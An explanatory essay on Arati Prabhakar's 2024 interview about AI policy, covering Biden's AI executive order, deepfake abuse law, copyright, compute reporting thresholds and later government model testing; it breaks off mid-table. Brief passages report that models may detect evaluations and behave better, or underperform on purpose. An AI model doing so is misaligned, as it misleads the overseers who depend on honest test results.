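# Arati Prabhakar's Decoder interview on AI policy and Biden's AI executive order

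## The interview, the adviser's office and the 2023 executive order

As President Joe Biden's science and technology adviser from October 2022 to January 2025, Arati Prabhakar ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In late June 2024, Nilay Patel, who edits the technology site The Verge and hosts its podcast Decoder, interviewed her for about an hour. They talked mostly about AI: which harms the government should deal with first, what Biden asked of AI companies in his October 2023 executive order, and how far anyone could control the technology. The Verge published the transcript as *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'*.

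Patel's *Biden's top tech advisor on why AI safety is a "today problem"* (2024) came out on 15 July. Patel had recorded the episode a couple of days before the first presidential debate, and he warned listeners that it would not cover the president's age or the campaign. The order was then eight months old. Its earliest deadlines had passed, and those for the main testing guidelines were a month away.

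Patel starts by asking what the office does, who works there and how Prabhakar decides what to work on. He then turns to who pays for American research and to AI firms that present themselves as national champions. The long middle of the interview covers AI harms (especially deepfakes), the difference between regulating AI models and regulating what people do with them, how much better chatbots will get, copyright and free speech. Patel reaches the executive order itself only near the end, when he asks about safety tests. The interview then turns to semiconductors and ends with a question about which small research fields might become large ones. Prabhakar picks social science that draws on data and AI.

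She came to AI policy from a background in semiconductors. She finished a doctorate in applied physics at Caltech in 1984, with a thesis on semiconductor materials, then went to Washington on a congressional fellowship and wrote a study of microelectronics research. From 1986 she worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *How does this country do big things?* (2023), she became director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1993, spent 15 years in Silicon Valley as an executive and venture capitalist, and ran DARPA from 2012 to 2017. In a talk excerpted in Hughes's *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage from Trump-era research cuts* (2025), she said the favorite word was "risk" at DARPA and "careful" at NIST.

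ChatGPT appeared a month after Prabhakar took office, and by her account AI "hijacked" most of her first year. In March 2023 she carried a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what the chatbot could do. They asked it to explain a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware to a first grader, then to write a Supreme Court brief about it, then to turn it into a song in the style of Bruce Springsteen. She described the scene to Steven Levy of Wired in an interview that Ben's Bites reproduced. She said Biden already knew about AI, but the demonstration gave him direct experience of it, and his sense of urgency changed in that period.

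### What the office can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the president scientific and technical analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). Prabhakar describes two roles: advising the president on anything involving science and technology, and looking after the country's research system, especially the part that dozens of federal agencies run.

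Patel asked Prabhakar whether she spends money on research projects or can tell people to stop things. "No, I don't do that," she answered. At DARPA and NIST she had an agency and a budget, but OSTP has what she calls a very tiny budget and about 140 people, nearly all of them on loan from other agencies, universities or nonprofits. She says the loans are deliberate, because the work needs people who know different parts of government. The Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* gives a more practical reason: borrowing lets the office employ more people than Congress pays for.

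Dean Ball, who later worked at OSTP under President Trump, was blunter, telling Statecraft that the office has no formal power and that on technology it tends to end up as "the little brother" of the National Security Council. But the director does have access to the president. E&E News' *Her job* notes that Prabhakar was also assistant to the president, with a direct line to Biden.

So her influence runs through other people's authority, and she lists three routes for it:

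- An agency can act under the laws and budget it already has.
- The president can issue an executive order, still under existing law, to make a matter urgent across the government.
- The White House can ask Congress for legislation.

Her record on AI suggests a fourth, persuading companies. OSTP initiated a meeting on 4 May 2023 between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The meeting led to voluntary commitments, including to test for problems early and to watermark AI-generated content. Fifteen companies had signed up by that autumn. Prabhakar told Issues in Science and Technology that the commitments "will not take all the problems off the table", and they gave her office no way to punish a company that broke them.

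### Models, systems and the order

Much of what Prabhakar says about AI depends on the difference between a model and a system. An AI model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system is the product or machine that contains it, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. She tells Patel that people never interact with a model by itself, only with a system. The same model can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

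A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it does. During training, the computer makes a prediction from some data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, which is one reason models are hard to contain once their weights are released or leaked. Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make an AI system fail or do harm, so that its developers learn of the flaws first.

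These terms appear in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal agencies. It can tell them how to use powers that Congress has given them, but it cannot create new ones. The next president can cancel it, as Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. Under the usual limits in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, agencies carry out the order only as far as the law and their budgets allow, and nobody can go to court to enforce it. Independent regulators fall outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden could only encourage them to act.

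Within those limits it was very large, about 20,000 words. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Eight principles organize them, and the instructions under each give a better idea of the order than the principles do:

1. Safety and security: NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming.
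2. Innovation and competition: the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had 90 days to speed up visas for AI specialists.
3. Workers: agencies had to study how AI might disrupt jobs and what could soften the blow.
4. Civil rights: agencies had to look at AI in criminal justice and in public benefits.
5. Consumers: agencies had to enforce the laws they already had and identify where they needed more authority.
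6. Privacy: NIST had a year to write guidelines on differential privacy, a way of publishing facts about a group while provably limiting what they reveal about any one member.
7. The government's own use of AI: the White House budget office had 150 days to issue rules for agencies, each of which had to appoint a chief AI officer.
8. Leadership abroad: the Commerce Department had 270 days to plan how to promote AI standards with other countries.

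OSTP had a modest share of the work under the order. It had to draw up a framework to encourage makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and to help plan a surge in government hiring of AI experts. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the new White House AI Council, which coordinated the whole effort. Prabhakar was one of 28 other named members.

When Patel asks about safety test results, she tells him that most of the order deals with "the applications, the use of AI", and that the reporting rule is the part about models. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department only when they trained a model with more than a very high amount of compute. The order's text mostly supports this, though it also addresses models in the red-teaming guidelines, in planned rules for cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models, and in a study of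 models whose weights anyone can download. By a rough count, models account for about seven of the 27 requirements that Harris and Jaikaran list under safety and security, and for few of those under the other principles. But only the reporting rule put a duty directly on developers, since the other model provisions told agencies to write, propose or study something.

The order was deliberately broad. Prabhakar told Levy that fraud, discrimination, security risks and lost jobs would affect different people at different times, and that existing laws covered some of these harms but not others. She also hoped that rules for the government's own AI could help set wider norms, though she did not rely on this much because laws against discrimination in hiring and lending already applied to private companies, whether or not they used AI.

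### Public research and the national champions

Prabhakar is more comfortable discussing research funding, which she calls her day job. She tells Patel that the United States spends something like $800 billion a year on research and development, and that private industry pays for most of it. Her figure is right for the year she had in mind. The National Science Foundation, announcing a report on research trends, puts the 2021 total at $806 billion and says that business funding passed federal funding in the 1980s. The total grew to an estimated $993 billion in 2024, with business paying for about three quarters and the federal government for just under a fifth, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

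She does not regard this as a problem in itself. She says that in every industrializing economy, public money has seeded new industries whose research budgets then overtook the government's. Her concern is that companies leave out two kinds of work. One is basic research, since a company cannot keep the returns from findings that everybody can read. The other is what she calls public missions: national security, health, climate, and now the use of AI for things like weather forecasts and schools. Hendrix's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* covers an event OSTP held on this subject that same June. She adds that the work often calls for kinds of AI other than commercial language models, so the government cannot simply buy what it needs.

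The case for public money is strongest where no customer exists. In the talk that Hughes excerpted, Prabhakar recalled working for a chemicals manufacturer that did no research on the health effects of its own materials and counted on the government to do it. The case is weaker for another of her examples, faster drug development, because drug companies have a strong incentive to pay for that themselves. It has to rest there on the underlying basic science, or on diseases and preventive care that earn little.

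Patel also asks Prabhakar whether she is persuaded by an argument against regulation that he hears from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. They present themselves as American companies in a fight with an unconstrained China, and ask the government not to burden them with compliance costs or safety rules while they win it.

"That's not really what I would say we're hearing," Prabhakar replies. She is astonished by how often AI companies say, "Please do regulate us." The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) told clients the day after Biden signed the order that AI industry leaders had publicly asked for federal regulation, which supports her point. But this does not answer Patel's question, because a company can ask for regulation in general and fight every particular rule, or tell Congress one thing and its investors another. Prabhakar adds that the government should manage AI's risks in order to harness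 its benefits, which explains why she wants rules but not what disadvantage they would create in a race.

She had given a more direct answer a year earlier. At a conference in July 2023, she compared AI regulation to the brakes on a car: good rules let a country go faster because it knows it is in control. Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023) also quotes the reasoning behind the comparison, that people will not get the full power of AI until they trust it, so rules that make it trustworthy speed up its use. That seems plausible for hospitals or banks, where buyers are wary of a product that might fail. It is less convincing for a rule that only delays the training of a new model, since a rival without the rule gains that time. The comparison does not specify which kind of rule is at issue, which is the main thing one would need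 to know to assess the national champions argument.

Prabhakar takes the competition with China seriously. In the interview, she complains that Congress had just cut federal research while China raised its research spending by 10 percent, at a time when the lead in AI was still contested. Companies cite this rivalry as an argument against regulation, while she sees it as a reason to spend more public money.

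The last large subject is chips, where Prabhakar has her longest record and the country has already made the kind of public investment she wants. AI companies depend on Nvidia's processors, which are made in Taiwan, and in 2022 Congress put $52 billion into the CHIPS Act to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States. Patel asks whether the government should fund more university research on manufacturing processes, so that American firms do not miss the next change in the technology as Intel once did. Prabhakar says over $10 billion of the money does go to research, but "that's not where we fell down". By her account, American research stayed good for 40 years while the most advanced factories moved abroad, but each new generation of the technology then developed around those factories, and research eventually followed. She wants to bring the factories back first, with subsidies for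 Intel, Micron, the Taiwanese company TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, and then build up research around them. Her goal is to have a substantial portion of leading-edge production in the country, not all of it. She has less to offer when Patel asks for a plan to create competition for ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits and on which the entire supply chain depends. She calls this one of the hardest challenges, because the machines are so costly and complex, and says the United States is fortunate that the company is European and a good partner.

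## Acting on harmful uses: deepfakes, existing law and copyright

Patel asked Prabhakar whether she believed the AI companies' warnings that unregulated AI might kill everyone. She answered in part that devastating harms were already happening, and cited AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images, mainly of women and girls, that someone makes or shares without the subject's consent. "That's a today problem, and we need to get after it right now," she said, according to The Verge's transcript. She was referring to this imagery, but The Verge's headline applied the phrase "today problem" to AI in general, and the podcast's title applied it to AI safety as a whole. Prabhakar's position was that the government should act now on present harms while preparing for later ones.

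Prabhakar called this the first case in which generative AI had sped up an actual harm rather than a risk. People used such images to ruin lives long before AI, but image generators let them produce fakes "at a tremendous rate", and the damage can grow even if the models don't improve. She gave no figures, either in the interview or in a May 2024 Associated Press story carried by PBS, where she spoke of a "phenomenal acceleration". The acceleration is still easy to believe, since a convincing fake used to take skill and time.

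### Her method, and the law as it stood

Prabhakar follows the same steps each time, though she never lists them. She first names the application and the harm, because people tend to argue all at once about biased algorithms, misinformation and new weapons, which are different problems. She then wants agencies to enforce the laws that already cover the harm, companies to do what they can immediately, and Congress to deal with the rest.

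Prabhakar told Patel that fraud is illegal "and so is this kind of online degradation", so the difficulty is enforcing the law fast enough. For intimate deepfakes, this was only partly true in June 2024. States had been passing laws against non-consensual intimate images for over a decade, and some, such as New York's, expressly included digitally altered ones. Victims had been able to sue under federal law since 2022, but the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls it unsettled whether that right covers fakes. Congress did not create a specific federal crime until 2025. Prabhakar knew there was a gap, since her office was asking Congress at the time to strengthen protections for victims of AI-generated images.

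The 2023 order also addressed the subject, in a provision neither of them mentioned. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to label synthetic content and to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people. The deadline fell in the week of the interview. The provision concerned what AI tools can produce, so even for this harm the order did not deal only with how people use them.

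### The call to action

Prabhakar did not expect Congress to move quickly, so she went to companies. On 23 May 2024, she and Jennifer Klein, then director of the White House Gender Policy Council, published a call to action on image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both real and AI-generated images (Prabhakar and Klein, 2024). They appealed mostly to the businesses that abusers rely on, reasoning that a site selling fake nudes needs someone to process its payments, host it and distribute its app. The White House (2024) announced the companies' responses on 12 September.

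| Who | What the White House asked for in May | What companies announced in September |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firms | Restrict service to sites and apps whose main business is this abuse | Cash App and Square were curbing payments |
| Cloud providers and app stores | Restrict services marketed for making sexual images without consent; set rules for app developers | No specific measure by a cloud provider or app store; GitHub, which hosts code, banned sharing tools designed for the purpose |
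| Makers of mobile apps and operating systems | Protect images stored on devices and prevent sharing without consent | No measure of this kind |
| Online platforms | Take part in services that help victims remove images | Meta built two such services into its reporting system; Microsoft was testing removal of duplicates from Bing; Snap promised better reporting |

Five AI developers (Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI) also promised to source their training data responsibly, remove nude images from it "when appropriate", and stress-test their models to keep them from producing this material.

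Prabhakar told Patel that some payment processors already had suitable terms of service and "just need to enforce it". Asking them to do so was probably the most useful request. The 19th (2024), a news site, reported that cutting off payments had already proved an effective way to force action. But only two payment services appeared in the announcement. The request to device companies was a poor fit for deepfakes. Better protection for stored photos helps people whose real intimate images might leak, but someone making a fake can start from an ordinary clothed photo on social media.

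Nobody could enforce the commitments. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, told The 19th that voluntary commitments can let companies set the standards by which others judge them, and Nicole Gill of the nonprofit Accountable Tech pointed out that few resources went into checking whether companies kept their promises. X, Elon Musk's social network, was not on the White House list, but The 19th reported that it signed separate voluntary principles that civil society groups published the same day. Sixteen months later, X was at the centre of the largest scandal of this kind so far.

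### Photoshop, toolmakers and the laptop

Patel told Prabhakar he often hears the objection that people could already do this in Photoshop, so the rules should stay the same. He gave part of the answer himself, which is that Photoshop takes skill while an image generator needs only a request. Prabhakar's point about the rate of production supplies the rest. The objection is also weak against a policy that regulates use, because a law against publishing fake nudes can apply equally to both tools.

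His harder question was where to put the restriction. He asked whether the government should tell Adobe, Nvidia or Apple not to allow it, and whether the law would punish only users or also limit what toolmakers may build. Prabhakar wanted to "reframe your question into a system". She said no single measure fixes the problem, but many together can shrink it. This reasonably explains why she wrote to payment firms, but it does not answer his question. She left it to Congress to decide whether the maker of an image generator breaks the law when a customer misuses it.

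Patel then said the government forbids him very little on his laptop. He cannot counterfeit money, and printer drivers refuse to print a dollar bill, but he can download an open AI model and run it however he likes. If such a model would help him make a bomb, he said, "all the rest of it might not matter", and the government might have to regulate the hardware. Prabhakar returned to how people use the technology, pointing out that counterfeiting would be illegal even if printers allowed it and that the authorities go after people who do it. She treated controlling the models themselves as a separate and much harder problem.

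Her reply works where the police can find the offender and punishment afterwards is enough. It works less well for the bomb, and only partly for intimate images, which people can keep copying after a conviction. The developers' promises about training data also cannot change the models already in circulation. The 19th cites research by the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in one of the largest open training datasets. The dataset was taken down, but many people had already downloaded it or trained models on it.

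### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The legislation came under the next president, Donald Trump, who signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on 19 May 2025.

It created a federal crime of knowingly publishing intimate images of a real person online without consent, effective immediately. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must show that:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
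- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. In cases involving minors, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish is also a crime. The Act defines a fake, or "digital forgery," as an intimate image, created or altered by AI or other technological means, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The same rule therefore covers images made with Photoshop and with AI, but not obvious fakes.

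The second part gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find any known identical copies. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content or regularly publish such images, but not to email or broadband providers.

The Congressional Research Service found a weakness in the Act's drafting. The criminal part deals separately with "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the former. A court could conclude that platforms have no duty to remove AI fakes, though the opposite reading seems more natural because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Platforms might also invoke Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields them from many claims over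 what their users post. Critics object that the safe course for a platform is to remove whatever anyone reports, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no way to appeal.

Congress answered Patel's question by putting duties on the person who publishes the image and on the platform that hosts it. The Act does not make it an offence to create a fake and keep it private, or to supply the tool used to make it.

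The first conviction came on 7 April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reported in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that James Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He harassed at least six women with real and fake nude images, sent fake videos of one to her co-workers, and made abusive images of boys from his community. In September he received 15 years in prison, 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that term probably reflects his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, since the new offence carries two or three years. The case therefore partly supports Prabhakar's view that existing law already reached much of this conduct. It also shows the limits of enforcement against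 someone with many tools to choose from. Strahler called and messaged his victims over six months, which must have made him easier to catch than an anonymous stranger.

Other criminal enforcement has followed. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes two arrests by federal authorities in New York. The Justice Department also seized web domains that carried fake sexual images and videos of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

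The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman wrote to remind 15 large companies of the duty, including Apple, Meta and X. On the day of the deadline, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore their removal requests. A day later it warned 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. They faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But the violation the FTC described was failing to give victims a way to request removal of images from the companies' sites. This Act did not allow the agency to order the companies to stop creating fake nudes.

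### Grok

That gap came up again on a much larger scale with Musk's chatbot Grok. In December 2025 it began offering image generation and editing to all its users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. By January users were producing realistic sexualized images of real people, some of whom appeared to be children, which drew a global backlash. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how, because the tool was built into X, a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, have Grok sexualize it, and circulate the result on X.

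The call to action was poorly suited to this case. Pressure on payment firms and hosts works against a small company that depends on them, but here the same group of companies owned both the image generator and the social network. The Act's removal duty didn't help victims in January either, because it would not take effect for another four months. The Act's criminal part was in force, and Section 230 does not protect a company from federal criminal charges, but prosecutors would have had to prove that the company knowingly published particular images.

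States used laws they already had. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered xAI, which developed Grok, to stop creating and distributing such images. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) cites the state's civil laws as well as the criminal ban on child sexual abuse material. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection statutes. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). The companies' AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should face prosecution.

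The two sides have each taken up one half of Patel's question. The company says that users are responsible, and in July it sued one, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. This was the company's first lawsuit of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Oregon argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Both states' cases are still open. If Oregon wins, Prabhakar's second step will have gone further than she suggested, because an ordinary consumer law will have been applied to the toolmaker as well as the user.

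Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law at Techdirt and has no sympathy for Grok, thinks the company has a good case because the law is far too broad. This is some evidence for Prabhakar's preference for regulating uses rather than tools, although a more carefully written ban might do better in court.

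### Deepfakes of politicians

Patel, who used to be a copyright lawyer, had also raised free speech with Prabhakar. He said that telling a computer what it may not make is a kind of speech regulation, and that the First Amendment is "sort of in your way". He asked how she would write a rule on deepfakes when people want to stop them but some also want to make one of Biden or Trump during an election.

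Prabhakar told Patel to ask Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had written a bill on the subject. She added that the law has always limited speech because abusing it can cause harm. This is true, but it does not help separate deceptive fakes from satire, which Patel found difficult. She then turned to an older kind of AI that she said gets less attention than generative AI. It uses personal data to learn what keeps people engaged, and selects what they see in their feeds. A privacy law, she said, would cut off some of that data and slow the spread of bad information. This answer is partial but useful, because a privacy law does not depend on a post's content and so should meet fewer constitutional objections than a ban on certain images.

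Congress avoided the question of political deepfakes when it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers only intimate images and exempts matters of public concern. The Congressional Research Service says courts may still apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The highest courts of six states have upheld comparable criminal laws, most of them under that test. Those rulings would do little to support a ban on fake speeches by candidates, because the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly.

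### Copyright as new ground

Prabhakar could say that the conduct behind most harms was already illegal, but copyright was her best example of a harm for which she could not. AI companies train models on enormous numbers of books, songs and web pages, usually without permission, and defend this as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use serves a different purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

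Record companies had sued several AI companies just before the interview. Patel called the AI industry's legal position a "house of cards" and asked whether copyright might end up regulating AI more than any White House policy. Prabhakar did not know, and she was not aware of any official position on whether fair use covers training. She said the courts and businesses would have to sort it out, and that businesses had to decide what they considered fair value. The 2023 order had also postponed the question. It asked the Patent and Trademark Office to recommend executive action on copyright, but only after the Copyright Office had finished a study of AI.

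Courts have resolved some of the copyright questions. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training was fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though the judge in Meta's case said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over separate claims about pirated books, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). The settlement covered how the company obtained the books, so it did not establish a price for training. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the AI developer ROSS Intelligence's use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool was not fair use. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling did not settle whether training generative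 AI is fair use. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026) notes that the suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. Copyright has made using pirated sources risky, but it has not yet stopped anyone from training a chatbot on lawfully obtained text.

Prabhakar was more interested in data that nobody can scrape. A model that proposes good drug candidates would benefit from clinical data on what happens inside patients, but each pharmaceutical company guards its own as its crown jewels. She wanted the companies to agree on how to compensate each other so that someone could train a model on all of it, and she called this "the same core issue" as the dispute over chatbots. Patel thought the two were different, and he was right. A drug company can refuse access until someone offers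 a price, while a writer whose work is already online has to rely on a court. Copyright also does not protect facts, so companies keep trial results from competitors mainly through secrecy. They would still have to negotiate a contract even if a court ruled clearly on fair use.

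## The order's reporting rule for large models, and what replaced it

As a journalist, Patel was most interested in the order's requirement that AI companies share their safety test results and methods with the government, and he asked whether they were doing so. Prabhakar recalled that the requirement applied above a certain amount of training compute. "I am not aware that we've yet hit that threshold," she said in The Verge's transcript, though she thought companies were just getting there. The Commerce Department was still putting its guidelines in place.

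Patel then asked what she would hope to learn from the results. She said it would help to know which companies were using more compute, since that could bring big advances and new risks. Her answer was about who is training models, which Patel had just said he wasn't asking about, and she never said what she would look for in a safety test.

### What companies had to report

The rule is in section 4.2 of the 2023 order. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, for legal authority over private companies. Some doubted that the law gave him this authority. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, asked the Commerce Department for records of its legal authority two weeks after Biden signed the order and sued for them in January 2024, according to the complaint in *AFPF v. Dept of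 Commerce* (2024).

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order's text in the Federal Register defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they could. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

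Companies had to report three things on an ongoing basis:

- any current or planned training of such a model, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- how the model performed in red-teaming, and what they had done to make it safer.

The red-team reports were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, which was not due until July 2024. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and whether a model could copy itself. Section 4.2 required companies to report these tests but not to run them, so a company that ran few tests would have had little to report. It also gave Commerce no power to stop the release of a model that did badly.

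### The thresholds in practice

It is hard to tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used compute as a stand-in until Commerce could write its own technical conditions. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power if the machines were in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

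The smallest cluster that an owner had to report could train a reportable model in about a month. At its full theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, it would reach the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs get only part of that speed, and at 40% use the same job takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster could reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes at full speed, so much smaller clusters, which nobody had to report, could train a reportable biological model.

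To estimate a model's training compute, researchers usually multiply 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is there because the computer does about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses:

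6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

This is just over the threshold. For comparison, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1 about a month after the interview, and said it had trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the threshold.

### Was anyone reporting?

Prabhakar was probably right about finished general-purpose models, since none released by June 2024 is known to have passed 10^26. But the duty also covered planned training, so a company that intended to build a model this large was supposed to report before it started. OpenAI had announced in late May that it was training its next frontier model. The order's wording is a little confusing, because it requires reports on planned activities while the interim threshold refers to a model that "was trained" with that much compute.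 Still, it's hard to see why a company would have to report its plans if the duty began only after training ended.

In a fact sheet of 29 January 2024, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information, especially safety test results. Patel could reasonably have concluded that results were coming in. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter if they had passed the thresholds or planned to within six months. It said it had already run a pilot survey that year. So Commerce was collecting some information, but neither announcement included the names of the companies that had answered or what they had said.

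Neither Patel nor Prabhakar mentioned the biological threshold. That same week, on 25 June 2024, the startup EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, and said it had used more than 10^24 operations to train it, which is more than ten times the threshold.

The first general-purpose model known to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at between 4 and 5 × 10^26, and that of Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Musk said Grok 3 had finished its main training run in early January 2025. Trump rescinded the order about two weeks later, before the model came out and before Commerce had finalized its proposed rule. Leading companies now seldom publish their training compute, but the strongest models of 2026 are very likely well past the threshold.

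So the rule lapsed at about the time it would have started to matter. If Prabhakar's account is right, the government got little from it beyond some information about companies' plans.

### The AI Safety Institute and the quality of tests

Prabhakar told Patel that the AI Safety Institute, the testing body within NIST, "was started in the executive order", which is slightly off. The order required NIST to write test guidelines but did not name an institute. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, on 1 November 2023, largely to do that work.

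Prabhakar said that benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to compare models, "don't really tell you that much" about what happens when people use a model. The institute had begun by getting companies to agree on the best current methods of red-teaming. She thought that was exactly the right place to start, but called those methods "not very good compared to the scale of the challenge" and wanted companies and universities to do much more research on them.

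She has a point about benchmarks. A score measures how often a model answers a fixed set of questions correctly, but someone who relies on the model every day needs it to handle questions worded in many different ways.

A model may also recognize a red-teaming test, a difficulty she did not mention. Some evaluations give a model a chance to misbehave and check whether it does. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. A newer model that does better than an older one may be safer, or just better at detecting the test.

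This is less of a problem for tests of what a model *can* do. A model that finds a serious software vulnerability has shown that it can, whether or not it suspects it is being tested. The main worry is that a model might underperform on purpose. The distinction matters for the policy that followed because the Trump administration built its review around a capability test.

### From the institute to the 2026 order

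The rescission ended the reporting duty but not the government's testing. In August 2024, two months after the interview, the AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not depend on the order. The institute also set up a taskforce with experts from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to test models for national security risks. In June 2025, Commerce re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

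On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model is capable of. In this respect the government now gets more than the 2023 order required, because CAISI tests models directly, whereas Section 4.2 entitled the government to a company's account of its own tests. The public gets little information under either arrangement, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier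 companies.

The 2026 order came four weeks later. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and officials argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory a testing program should be. The text Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The agencies had to include a threshold in the test, above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would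 choose those partners together.

| | 2023 order, section 4.2 | 2026 order, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
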